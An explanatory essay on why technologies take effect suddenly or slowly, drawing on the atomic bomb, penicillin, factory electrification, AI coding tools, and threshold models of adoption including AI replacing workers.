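The first atomic bombs brought no jump in the area destroyed per raid, but a large one in the area destroyed per aircraft. The firebombing of Tokyo destroyed more than three times the area that the Hiroshima bomb did and killed at least as many people. But the Hiroshima bomber destroyed about 80 times the area that each bomber over Tokyo did, and about 450 times the average per bomber across all 93 raids. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *Strategic Bombing Surveys* estimates that the atomic bomb multiplied one bomber's destructive power by 50 to 250 times, depending on the target.

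The Survey also estimated how many B-29s, the largest American bombers of the war, would have been needed to do the same damage with ordinary bombs. Its detailed report gives 210 for Hiroshima and 120 for Nagasaki, while its summary gives 220 and 125. The lower figures come to 3,300 tons of bombs. American aircraft dropped 42,700 tons on Japan in July, according to the *United States Strategic Bombing Survey*. At that rate, the two atomic bombs did as much damage as two or three days of ordinary bombing.

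Deaths rose much more sharply than the area destroyed. The two bombs caused about a third of the 330,000 civilian deaths that the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey (1946) attributes to nine months of air attack, but only about 4% of the destruction by area. Heat, radiation and surprise explain some of the difference. Hiroshima had sounded the all-clear 45 minutes before the bomb exploded. Nagasaki had tunnels for tens of thousands of people, but only about 400 were inside, and nearly all of those away from the entrances were unhurt. A second country attacked in this way would have known more about what one aircraft could do.

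War production suffered less than the population. Hiroshima's large factories stood on the outskirts, and *The Effects of the Atomic Bombings* estimates that plants responsible for nearly three-quarters of the city's output could have been working normally within 30 days. Trains were running through the city two days after the bombing. Nagasaki's industry was hit harder, and the Survey thought its steel works would need a year to resume substantial production.

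### Cost

AI Impacts found that the bombs brought no clear gain in cost-effectiveness, measured as explosive energy per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. The same energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 if one counts only the cost of making another bomb, and about $111,000 if one divides the cost of the whole project among the nine bombs built by the summer of 1946.

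The lower figure depends on an anecdote. Before the flight to Nagasaki, an admiral asked the pilot what his bomb cost, and the pilot answered, "About $25 million." Strategists writing soon after the war put the cost at about $1 million, less than the price of two B-17 bombers. If they were right, the same energy cost about $670, a sixteenth of the price of TNT. The answer therefore depends on how much of the factories' cost is assigned to each bomb.

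Energy per dollar is also the wrong measure if the aim is destruction. The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as 15,000 tons of TNT but did only as much damage as 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs, so comparing energy overstates its destructiveness about sevenfold. Counting only the cost of explosives, however, understates the atomic bomb's advantage. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, points out that an atomic bomb needs one aircraft where ordinary bombs need many, and that aircraft and crews seem to have cost much more than the bombs they carried. She suspects that the cost of a complete attack fell more abruptly than the cost of the explosion.

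For the Second World War alone, the Manhattan Project was very poor value as a way of destroying cities. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the spending up to August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, or $5 billion for each of the four devices produced. That is nearly two-thirds as much as the $31.5 billion the United States spent on all its bombs, mines and grenades. It produced two attacks equivalent to about a thousandth of the 3.4 million tons of bombs that Allied aircraft dropped in Europe and the Pacific. But NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, calculates that 84% of the money went to producing uranium at Oak Ridge and plutonium at Hanford, and those plants could go on making material for more bombs.

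### Why Japan surrendered

The bombs could also affect the war through fear of more bombs, and physical damage is a poor measure of that effect. Japan was already losing badly. The blockade had stopped its oil imports by April 1945, and the Survey estimated that by August the loss of imports alone would have cut war production to 40–50% below its 1944 peak. Since May, the six members of Japan's Supreme War Direction Council had been discussing how to end the war, and they hoped that the Soviet Union would mediate. Three were ready to accept the Allies' demand for unconditional surrender, while the other three wanted to fight on unless they got better terms.

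Early on 9 August, three days after Hiroshima, the Soviet Union attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria. The Nagasaki bomb fell later that morning. The council was still split three to three, so the prime minister took the question to Emperor Hirohito, who decided to surrender.

Sadao Asada in *The Shock of the Atomic Bomb and Japan's Decision to Surrender* (1998) and Richard Frank in *Downfall* (1999) argue that the bombs were the main reason Japan surrendered. Asada cites the emperor's remark to his foreign minister on 8 August, before the Soviet attack, that the new weapon meant the war had to end. Frank relies heavily on Japanese messages that American codebreakers read that summer. They show the army rushing troops to Kyushu, where it correctly expected the Americans to land, in the hope of inflicting such heavy losses that the Allies would offer better terms. The atomic bomb undermined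 this plan because the Americans might never need to land if they could destroy a city with one aircraft.

Tsuyoshi Hasegawa's *Racing the Enemy* (2005) gives more weight to the Soviet attack, which ended all hope of mediation, than to the bomb. The council did not meet to discuss surrender until 9 August, three days after Hiroshima but only hours after the invasion of Manchuria. When the emperor told his soldiers and sailors on 17 August to lay down their arms, he mentioned the Soviet entry into the war but not the bomb. Robert Pape, a political scientist, argues in *Why Japan Surrendered* (1993) that Japan's leaders had not given in after American bombers burned more than 60 cities, so the loss of two more was unlikely to move them. In his view, they surrendered because the blockade and the Soviet advance showed that the army could not carry out its plan to defend the home islands.

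Most of this evidence can be read another way. The emperor's public broadcast on 15 August did mention the bomb, and he had an obvious reason to mention the Soviet Union to troops who were fighting it. The council may have met late partly because it took time to confirm what had hit Hiroshima.

The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded from interviews with surviving Japanese leaders that Japan would certainly have surrendered before the end of 1945, and probably before November, even without the bombs, the Soviet attack or a planned invasion. The historian Barton Bernstein reexamined those interviews in 1995 and found that they gave little support for the dates. The Survey also had a reason to favor this conclusion, because its main argument was that conventional air power had been enough. It still gave the bombs some role, since it thought the prime minister had used the fear of more atomic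 attacks to bring the emperor into the discussion.

The bombs probably brought the surrender forward, but the two bombings and the Soviet attack came too close together for anyone to show by how much. If the Survey was right, the bombs and the Soviet attack together shortened the war by at most four and a half months, and probably by less than three. Those months would have been terrible, because the air force planned to raise its bombing to 115,000 tons a month.

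Any effect the bombs had also depended on how many more Japan's leaders expected. On 9 August the war minister told the cabinet that the Americans might have another hundred. The Manhattan Project had produced one more, and the figure of a hundred came from a captured American pilot who had made it up.

### Too few bombs for a short war

In 1946 the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued in *The Absolute Weapon* that armed forces had existed mainly to win wars and must now exist mainly to avert them. He reasoned that no defence could stop every bomber and even a few atomic bombs would be a disaster, so an attacker could gain nothing if the victim could still strike back. Once each side could destroy the other's cities, more bombs would bring little advantage. The Survey also wrote that year that the threat of immediate retaliation should deter any aggressor.

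Brodie was describing a world with many bombs on both sides. The United States had nine at the end of 1946, and the Soviet Union did not test one until 1949. The table gives official figures from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. Next to them are the higher estimates in *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* from NRDC, an American environmental group. The last column multiplies the official number by 2,700 tons, the weight of ordinary bombs the Survey estimated would be needed to match the Nagasaki bomb on a target without hills in the way.

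| Year | Bombs, official | Bombs, NRDC | Total power (megatons) | Equivalent in ordinary bombs (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 | 5,000 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 | 24,000 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 | 35,000 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 | 135,000 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 | 460,000 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 9.53 | 810,000 |

Even if every bomb had reached its target, the entire 1947 atomic stockpile would have done less damage than the ordinary bombs dropped on Japan in July 1945. The 1950 stockpile was equivalent to about 60% of the tonnage dropped on Germany, which took years of bombing and an invasion to defeat. The 1950 figure is somewhat low because the average atomic bomb had become more powerful by then. These comparisons also leave out the shock of so much destruction within days. But they help explain why American planners still expected a long war with armies and navies.

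The planners wanted many more bombs than the army had. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) mentions an estimated need for 400, at a time when the army had fewer than a dozen of the cores that provide the explosion and technical trouble threatened to close part of the Hanford plant. Such estimates depended on how much one bomb could destroy. A memo of 26 September 1945 in the War Department's *Correspondence (“Top Secret”) of the Manhattan Engineer District, 1942-1946* (1945) objects that the planners assumed each bomb would destroy four square miles and should have assumed at least twice that area. Bombers were also scarce. Of the 46 B-29s the air force had modified to carry atomic bombs, only 23 were still operational at the end of 1946.

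In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied the effect of the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but thought this would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor stop its army from advancing into western Europe. This estimate fits the Survey's 1946 judgment that atomic bombing could decide a war only with control of the air and an adequate supply of bombs.

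The supply of bombs improved first. According to Los Alamos Science (1983), the spring 1948 tests at Eniwetok in the Pacific ended the practice of building bombs almost like laboratory equipment and opened the way to mass production. The official count of bombs more than tripled in 1949. The stock became large enough to matter in a major war in about 1949 or 1950, four or five years after the first bombs were used.

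### Hydrogen bombs and missiles

The next large change came from thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, which use a fission explosion to set off nuclear fusion. Between 1953 and 1955 the number of American weapons doubled, from 1,169 to 2,422, while their total power rose 40-fold, from 73 to 2,880 megatons. By AI Impacts' formula, this put total power only about three and a half years ahead of trend, because it had been doubling every year since 1950.

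The total power of the American arsenal peaked in 1960 at 20,491 megatons, which NTI equates to 1,366,000 Hiroshima bombs. That comparison exaggerates the arsenal's destructiveness, because the area destroyed grows more slowly than the energy released. By the two-thirds rule, the average American weapon of 1960, at 1.1 megatons, would have destroyed about 80 square miles, 17 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. But that was still more than five times the area that 279 bombers burned in Tokyo, and the United States had 18,638 nuclear weapons. In 1961 the arsenal's total power fell by almost half while the number of weapons rose by a fifth, so by then megatons were no longer a good measure of what the arsenal could do.

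Missiles removed most of the warning time. Grace estimates that the first intercontinental missile cut the minimum time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. The first successful test was in 1957, but by NRDC's count the United States had only six warheads on such missiles in 1959, compared with 7,000 on bombers.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) dates mutual assured destruction from the late 1950s. Under this doctrine, neither side dares to launch a large nuclear attack, because enough of the other side's weapons would survive to destroy the attacker. Brodie had described a similar situation in 1946, but it took both sides more than a decade of building weapons to reach it.

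It is even harder to establish whether deterrence has kept the peace than why Japan surrendered. *Atomic Audit*, a Brookings study quoted by AI Impacts, notes that some observers take the absence of a third world war as proof that nuclear weapons were worth their cost, which for the United States exceeded $5 trillion by the late 1990s. But it says nobody validated the early belief that these weapons were a cheap form of defence. Nuclear weapons also did not prevent smaller wars, such as the one in Korea, which the United States fought from 1950 to 1953 without using any of its hundreds of bombs.

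In 1945, explosive energy per kilogram clearly jumped, by a factor of about 2,000, as did the destruction one aircraft could cause, by a factor of 50 to 250. The total destruction the United States could inflict on an enemy did not jump, because its conventional bombers were already causing more than the atomic bombs did. That total exceeded anything seen in the Second World War only during the 1950s, as the number of nuclear weapons grew and hydrogen bombs replaced fission bombs. Historians still disagree about how much the atomic bombs hastened Japan's surrender and helped prevent later wars.

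## What delays the effects of an invention that already works?

The atomic bomb worked in 1945, but the United States needed four or five years to build enough of them to matter in a major war. Limited supply also delayed the effects of penicillin, one of the first antibiotics. Electric motors took much longer to have their full effect in factories, mostly because they raised output substantially only after the owner had rearranged or rebuilt the factory around them. Economists use the term *complementary inputs* for the other things a technology needs to have its full effect, such as buildings, skills and reorganised work.

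### Making enough penicillin

In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria around it on a culture plate. For the next twelve years penicillin was not yet a medicine, so the wait for production began only in 1940, when Howard Florey's team at Oxford showed that it protected mice from deadly bacteria. On 12 February 1941 Albert Alexander, a 43-year-old policeman, became the team's first patient. He began to recover, but the supply ran out and he died.

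AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) collects figures for the years that followed. In March 1942 American doctors used half the country's penicillin on one patient, and by June there was just enough to treat ten. A laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, worked on growing the mould in corn steep liquor, a cheap by-product of making starch. This research helped manufacturers produce 2.3 million doses by the spring of 1944, in time for the invasion of Normandy. By June 1945 they were making over 646 billion units a year.

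A dose was much less than a full treatment. The doctors who first used penicillin against syphilis, in 1943, gave each patient 48 injections, one every four hours for eight days, for a total of 1.2 million units. If a dose means one injection, 2.3 million doses would have treated about 48,000 such patients. At the June 1945 rate, production would have treated about 540,000 a year. The war probably shortened the delay, because the government wanted penicillin for its troops, but it also gave soldiers priority over civilians.

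### Why syphilis declined smoothly

AI Impacts found no jump worth more than ten years of progress in American deaths or cases of syphilis, one of the main diseases penicillin treated, despite this rapid increase in supply. The largest departure from the trend in deaths was worth five years of progress and came around 1940, before anyone had treated a patient with penicillin. Cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years, and the sharpest change, in 1944, was worth only four years of progress. But the case figures start in 1941, so there is hardly any earlier trend to compare them with.

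The time needed to scale up production explains only part of this. Deaths were already falling, perhaps because of a national campaign of testing, treatment and public education that began in 1938. Syphilis also tends to kill many years after infection, so even an instant cure for every new case would have reduced deaths slowly.

Penicillin was also not clearly better at curing patients who completed their treatment. The older arsenic and bismuth treatment cured more than 90% of them, but it took about a year and had serious toxic effects. Perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough of it, so it would have cured about 23 of every 100 people who started. Penicillin's reported success rate was 85% at first and later 60%, so if nearly everyone finished the course, it cured roughly three or four times as many. AI Impacts warns that these rates may not all measure the same thing.

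Even this advantage took time to reach most patients. They had to stay in the hospital because they needed injections day and night, and outpatient treatment became practical only in 1945, when doctors began to use penicillin mixed with oil and beeswax.

### Why swapping the engine for a motor gained little

Doctors could give penicillin using the syringes and hospitals they already had, but factory owners who bought electric motors had to change far more, as *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes.

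In a typical nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. Many of the first factory owners to buy large electric motors put them where the engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts.

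This saved little money because energy usually made up only 0.5 to 3% of production costs. Some owners went further and divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. They typically used 20 to 25% less coal, but even a 25% saving on 3% of costs makes a product less than 1% cheaper.

The larger gains came from *unit drive*, in which each machine has its own motor. Without overhead shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes anywhere in the building and let in more light. A faulty motor stopped only one machine. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. A 25% rise would cut the cost of those inputs per item by a fifth, far more than the saving on coal.

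Crocker's figures came from early adopters of electric drive, so the typical gain may have been smaller. But the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

### Why unit drive took until the 1920s

Unit drive was expensive to install. It often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines, which they had always built for belts. In 1904, several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted only 30% of their range. Many small firms couldn't afford a power plant and had to wait for electric utilities to reach them. In 1909, factories still generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity.

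David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow adoption of electric factories largely to the old factories, which still worked. Suppose an old factory makes a product for $90, not counting the building and machinery, which the owner has already paid for. A new electric factory would make it for $75, plus $25 to cover the new building and machinery. The owner keeps the old factory, because $90 is less than $100. A new competitor would have to pay for a building and machinery either way, so it chooses the electric design. In this example, the better technology spreads only as fast as firms expand or old factories wear out. One shoe factory in Maine was still using a motor to turn its old-fashioned shafts in 1962.

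Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how far the gains lagged behind the motors.

| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 |

By 1919 electric motors supplied more than half of factory power, yet output per hour had risen by only 28% in the previous twenty years, compared with 72% in the ten that followed. The share of electric power was a poor measure of progress because it included both motors that turned old shafts and motors that drove individual machines (unit drive). No one collected comprehensive figures on unit drive, but Devine concludes from engineering debates, textbooks and machine designs that it became the most common method only after the First World War.

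The surge in the 1920s had other causes besides electrification. David and Wright also stress the end of mass immigration from Europe, after which hourly wages rose by 50 to 70% relative to prices and employers became more selective about whom they hired. Assembly lines were spreading too. The best evidence that electrification contributed is that the industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from their buildings and machinery. Those industries may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't show how much of the surge came from motors.

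### The productivity J-curve

The economist Paul David used the history of electric power in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had so far done little for measured productivity. His later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), lists what a technology of this kind needs: new equipment, skills, forms of organisation, property law, regulation and habits of mind. He says these typically take decades to put in place.

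Measured productivity can even fall in the meantime. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the *productivity J-curve*. Firms that adopt a new technology spend heavily on training and reorganisation, but official statistics mostly don't count the results as output, so productivity looks too low while firms are making these investments. Later, the investments help produce goods that the statistics count, but the statistics still leave the investments out of the firm's inputs, so productivity growth looks too high.

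Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes goods worth $100,000 a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and reorganise the firm around a new technology. They then return to making goods, and the firm produces 15% more than before. The reorganisation costs the firm $2 million in goods the ten workers would have made. Suppose that upkeep and the required return on this investment cost another $500,000 a year.

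| | Measured output | Measured productivity | Productivity with the reorganisation counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 million | — | — |
| Years 1 and 2 | $9 million | 10% lower | unchanged |
| Year 3 onwards | $11.5 million | 15% higher | 10% higher |

The J-curve is hard to use as a forecast because a failing reorganisation would produce the same figures in the first two years. David acknowledges that firms may spend a lot on approaches they later abandon and that the gains are not guaranteed.

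An unrelated fall in productivity is also easy to mistake for part of a J-curve. Output per unit of capital in American manufacturing halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about 50% in ten years. Electrification can't have caused most of that fall, because more than half of it came before 1899, when motors supplied less than 5% of the power.

### From AI-written code to finished software

Software is a good place to test this account because developers' tools record each stage of their work. A developer saves a set of changes as a *commit*, then opens a *pull request* to propose adding one or more commits to the shared code. A colleague normally reviews the pull request. A *release* is a version of the software packaged for users.

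In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with other developers who had been similarly active at the same time the year before. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete tools, agents that work under supervision and agents that work alone.

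| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Developers may adopt AI tools just as they are about to get busier, which would exaggerate all these effects. To guard against this, the researchers matched developers on their activity over the previous twelve weeks and ran the same test on coding tools that don't use AI. The release figure may understate the gain, because a release with many new features counts the same as a minor update.

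Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human work, such as review. If AI multiplies the earlier output by A and the human work stays the same, then

multiple of output at the next stage = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ is how strongly the next stage initially depends on the earlier output, and σ is how easily more of that output can replace human work. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ −3 and means code is a poor substitute for review. If θ is one half, for example, 2.8 times as much code raises output at the next stage by only 24%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%.

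The gains shrink again when the software reaches users. The number of new apps rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, rose slightly in Google Play and hardly changed on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Their data also exclude most software that companies write for their own use.

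He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had called for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Their main estimate is that AI itself made developers about 1.46 times as productive by this measure. Two stricter methods give an average effect of 14 to 18%, though the researchers think those methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

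This doubling is consistent with the small rise in releases, because pull requests come in the middle of the process. He and his colleagues did not measure how much the extra code achieved for the company or its customers, but they found delays like those in the factories. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing for months as they used it more. The average gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from no effect. The newer repositories also used more modern programming languages, so the age of the code may not be the reason for the difference.

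Review became a bottleneck as well. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality did not collapse, although this measure would miss problems that take longer to appear.

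### Does software avoid the delay?

One objection to comparing AI with electric motors is that a firm can start using software without a new building, and AI adoption has been much faster. Electric motors took thirty years to go from under 5% of factory power to 78%. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written went from almost nothing to about 90% in little more than a year. The company put no limits on AI use, so it probably adopted AI faster than most, but He and colleagues also cite surveys showing that most developers now use AI every day.

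Output has not always grown as fast as adoption. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States but has raised developers' online code contributions by only 3.6%. Demirer and colleagues found a much larger increase, partly because their study measured how much developers' work changed after they adopted AI tools, including the newer agents. Still, both results suggest that the amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much more software people get.

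A stronger version of the objection is that AI can provide some of its own complementary inputs. AI tools took over much of the company's code review within months, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. The delay in software could therefore be much shorter than the decades that electrification took. AI would help less where the missing input is users' attention, a change in the law or physical equipment. Demirer and colleagues also warn that their estimates may not apply outside software.

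If AI removes a bottleneck quickly, the delayed gains could arrive quite suddenly. In the example above, 2.8 times as much code raised output by only 24% because the amount of review stayed the same. If AI tools then allowed 2.8 times as much review, output would rise to 2.8 times its original level, even if the tools had become no better at writing code.

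## How can gradual improvement lead to sudden adoption?

Removing a bottleneck can release delayed gains all at once, but steady improvement can also lead to sudden adoption without a bottleneck if many potential users are waiting for roughly the same level of performance. Economists describe this with a *threshold model*, in which each user adopts a technology once it is good enough for their purposes at its current price.

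### The threshold model

Let x stand for performance net of cost, so that x rises when the technology gets better or cheaper. Each user has a personal threshold and adopts when x reaches it. The adopters at any moment are therefore the people whose thresholds are no higher than x:

share adopted = F(x)

Here F is the cumulative distribution of thresholds, which gives the fraction of users with thresholds at or below any level. The share grows at the rate

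growth in share adopted = f(x) × growth in x

where f(x) measures how many users have thresholds close to x. Adoption can speed up while progress stays constant, simply because x has reached a range where many thresholds lie.

Suppose performance rises by one unit a year and users' thresholds for adoption follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). A tenth of users have thresholds more than 1.28 standard deviations below the average, and another tenth more than 1.28 above it. Performance must therefore rise by 2.56 standard deviations to take adoption from 10% to 90%.

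| Standard deviation of thresholds (units) | Years from 10% to 90% adoption | Share of users adopting in the busiest year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 68% |
| 2 | 5.1 | 20% |
| 8 | 20.5 | 5% |

The technology improves at the same pace in every row. If performance starts at zero and the average threshold is 10 units, the first 1% of users take almost nine years to adopt under the narrowest distribution of thresholds. Nearly everyone else then adopts in a little over two years. A forecaster who looked only at adoption figures would have almost nothing to extrapolate from, and thresholds are hard to measure before people act on them. For many uses of AI, reliability may be what has to reach the threshold.

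### Hybrid corn

The classic study of diffusion is *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957). Hybrid corn comes from crossing genetically different parent plants and gives higher yields. American farmers first used it on a large commercial scale in the early 1930s. Griliches fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed in each state and in smaller districts. Each curve describes when adoption began in an area, how steeply it rose and where it levelled off. A later article, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960), explains the differences between areas by how profitable the seed was in each.

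Some of the delay in adoption arose because seed companies had to breed separate corn varieties for each region's soil, climate and pests. They had the most reason to start where farmers grew a lot of corn. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, points out that an adoption curve for all the states combined would therefore be much more drawn out than the curves for individual states. Whether adoption looks sudden depends partly on which population one counts.

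Griliches did not explain why farmers in the same area switched at different times. Some may not yet have heard how good the seed was. David prefers the explanation that the seed was not equally profitable for everyone. Hybrid plants took more nutrients from the soil, so a farmer might need fertiliser, tanks to hold it, a new well and a way to control the extra weeds. After a bad harvest, he also needed enough cash to buy new seed. A well-informed farmer with little land or credit could therefore sensibly wait.

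Some of these differences seem to come from the users more than from the technology. *Technology Adoption From Hybrid Corn to Beta Blockers* compares American states' adoption of hybrid corn, tractors, computers and heart-attack treatment, and finds that some states were consistently early adopters.

### The mechanical reaper

David developed his threshold model in the 1960s to explain the slow spread of the reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. Obed Hussey and Cyrus McCormick patented rival reapers in 1833 and 1834, but farmers bought few until the mid-1850s. According to *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (Rhodes, 2016), McCormick sold two machines in 1840 and 29 in 1843. In 1859 he and his brothers sold more than 5,000.

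A reaper cost the same on a small farm as on a large one, but it saved more wages where there was more grain to cut:

break-even acreage = yearly cost of the reaper ÷ harvest wages saved per acre

If a reaper costs $20 a year and saves 50 cents an acre, for example, it pays on farms with more than 40 acres of grain. If wages rise and it saves 80 cents an acre, the break-even point falls to 25 acres. In the Midwest of the 1850s, railway building raised wages relative to the price of reapers, and farms were getting larger. David's original study put the break-even point 21 acres above the average farm's wheat acreage in 1849–53, but only 5 acres above it in the next four years. Sales could therefore surge without a sudden improvement in the machine.

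The economic historian Alan Olmstead objected that the reaper had improved a great deal, from a crude, unreliable prototype in the 1830s to a fairly well-engineered machine in the 1860s. The model can easily account for this, since a better machine also lowers the break-even acreage. His more serious objection was that farmers often shared reapers, so the acreage that mattered was the total that one machine could cut, on however many farms. Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, later found surprisingly many small farmers among the early buyers, as well as local markets where farmers could pay for reaping.

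A threshold for adopting the machine still existed, but farm size was a poor guide to whether a farm's owner had reached it. The traditional explanation for the surge in sales is the rise in wheat prices during the Crimean War of the mid-1850s, so the timing alone doesn't show that David was right.

### When adopters influence one another

So far, each user has decided without regard to the others. In the Bass model, which the marketing researcher Frank Bass published in 1969, people adopt partly because others have, and the product doesn't need to improve at all:

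growth in share adopted = (p + qA) × (1 − A)

Here A is the share that has already adopted, p is the rate at which people adopt on their own, and q is how strongly existing adopters influence others. If p is 0.03 and q is 0.38 a year, adoption takes about nine and a half years to go from 10% to 90%.

If p is close to zero, the Bass model gives a logistic curve like the ones Griliches fitted. But David shows that a threshold model can produce exactly the same curve with no influence between users, if the threshold falls by a constant percentage each year and users differ in a particular way. So we can't tell from the shape of an adoption curve which process produced it. But if a technology stops getting better or cheaper, the threshold model predicts that adoption will stop, while the Bass model predicts that it will continue until everyone has the product.

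Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number of other people who must act before that person joins in. His example is a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds for rioting are 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, the person with a threshold of 1 follows, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would riot alone. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, yet a reporter would probably describe the first crowd as violent and the second as peaceful.

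When users decide independently, wider differences between them make adoption more gradual, but influence can reverse this effect. Suppose the thresholds for joining a riot in a crowd of 100 are normally distributed with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, only about four people end up rioting, but if it is 13, nearly everyone does. The wider spread gives a few more people low thresholds, just enough to keep the riot growing.

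### Will AI replace workers gradually or suddenly?

Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, apply a simple cost threshold to jobs. A firm gives a task to AI when

AI cost + λ × AI risk < human cost + λ × human risk

where λ is how much the firm cares about risks such as errors, legal trouble and bad publicity. As AI gets cheaper, nothing happens until the left side falls below the right, and then the firm hands over the whole task. Banerjee and Singh predict that adoption will stay near zero and then spread rapidly, without following a smooth S-curve.

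This prediction may hold for one task in one firm, but it doesn't generally survive differences between firms. Suppose the risk-adjusted cost of using AI for a certain job falls by $5,000 a year, and the cost at which firms would switch varies between them with a standard deviation of $10,000. Each firm switches in a day, but the industry takes about five years to go from 10% to 90%:

2.56 × $10,000 ÷ $5,000 = 5.1 years

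The result is an ordinary S-curve. If the standard deviation were only $1,000, the change would be abrupt, taking about six months. Banerjee and Singh accept that firms with the same AI may decide differently, and that a single firm may switch gradually if its costs are not linear. Similarly, David argues that for technology in general, identical firms would all choose the same date to adopt, and any delay would come from suppliers who couldn't deliver fast enough.

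An industry could still switch abruptly if something lowered costs or risks for every firm at once. Banerjee and Singh give the example of a regulator approving an AI system, which removes much of the legal risk. In the example above, a single drop of about $26,000 at the right moment would take the industry from 10% to 90% adoption.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, finds that the same model can produce gradual or sudden replacement, depending on whether people and AI work in the same firms. In the paper's main example, each firm needs coding and writing skills, and human specialists score 9 in one and 1 in the other. Productivity also depends on *coordination*, or how well workers cooperate as a firm grows.

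In one simulation, AI coordinates almost as well as the best humans and its score in both skills rises from 3 to 3.4. A firm that employs both people and AI gradually cuts its human specialists from 4.58 to none (the model allows fractions of a worker). In the other simulation, AI's skills stay at 4 while its coordination improves from 0.80. Twelve specialists keep their jobs in all-human firms until AI coordination reaches about 0.85. At that point all-AI firms become cheaper, the all-human firms close, and all twelve lose their jobs at once.

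Adoption is gradual when a mixture of people and AI is more productive than either alone, because the best mixture shifts a little with each improvement in AI. It is sudden when mixing works badly, because firms are then all human or all AI, and a small cost advantage can decide which kind survives. In the simplest version of the sudden case, wages fall smoothly as AI improves, until they reach what workers could get elsewhere. Employment collapses only at that point, so falling wages could give some warning.

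Sudden adoption also depends on how similar human firms' costs are. Imas and colleagues derive their general result for a single type of human worker, and in that version all-human firms have the same costs. If costs differed between these firms, AI firms would probably drive them out one after another, and adoption across the industry would look more gradual.

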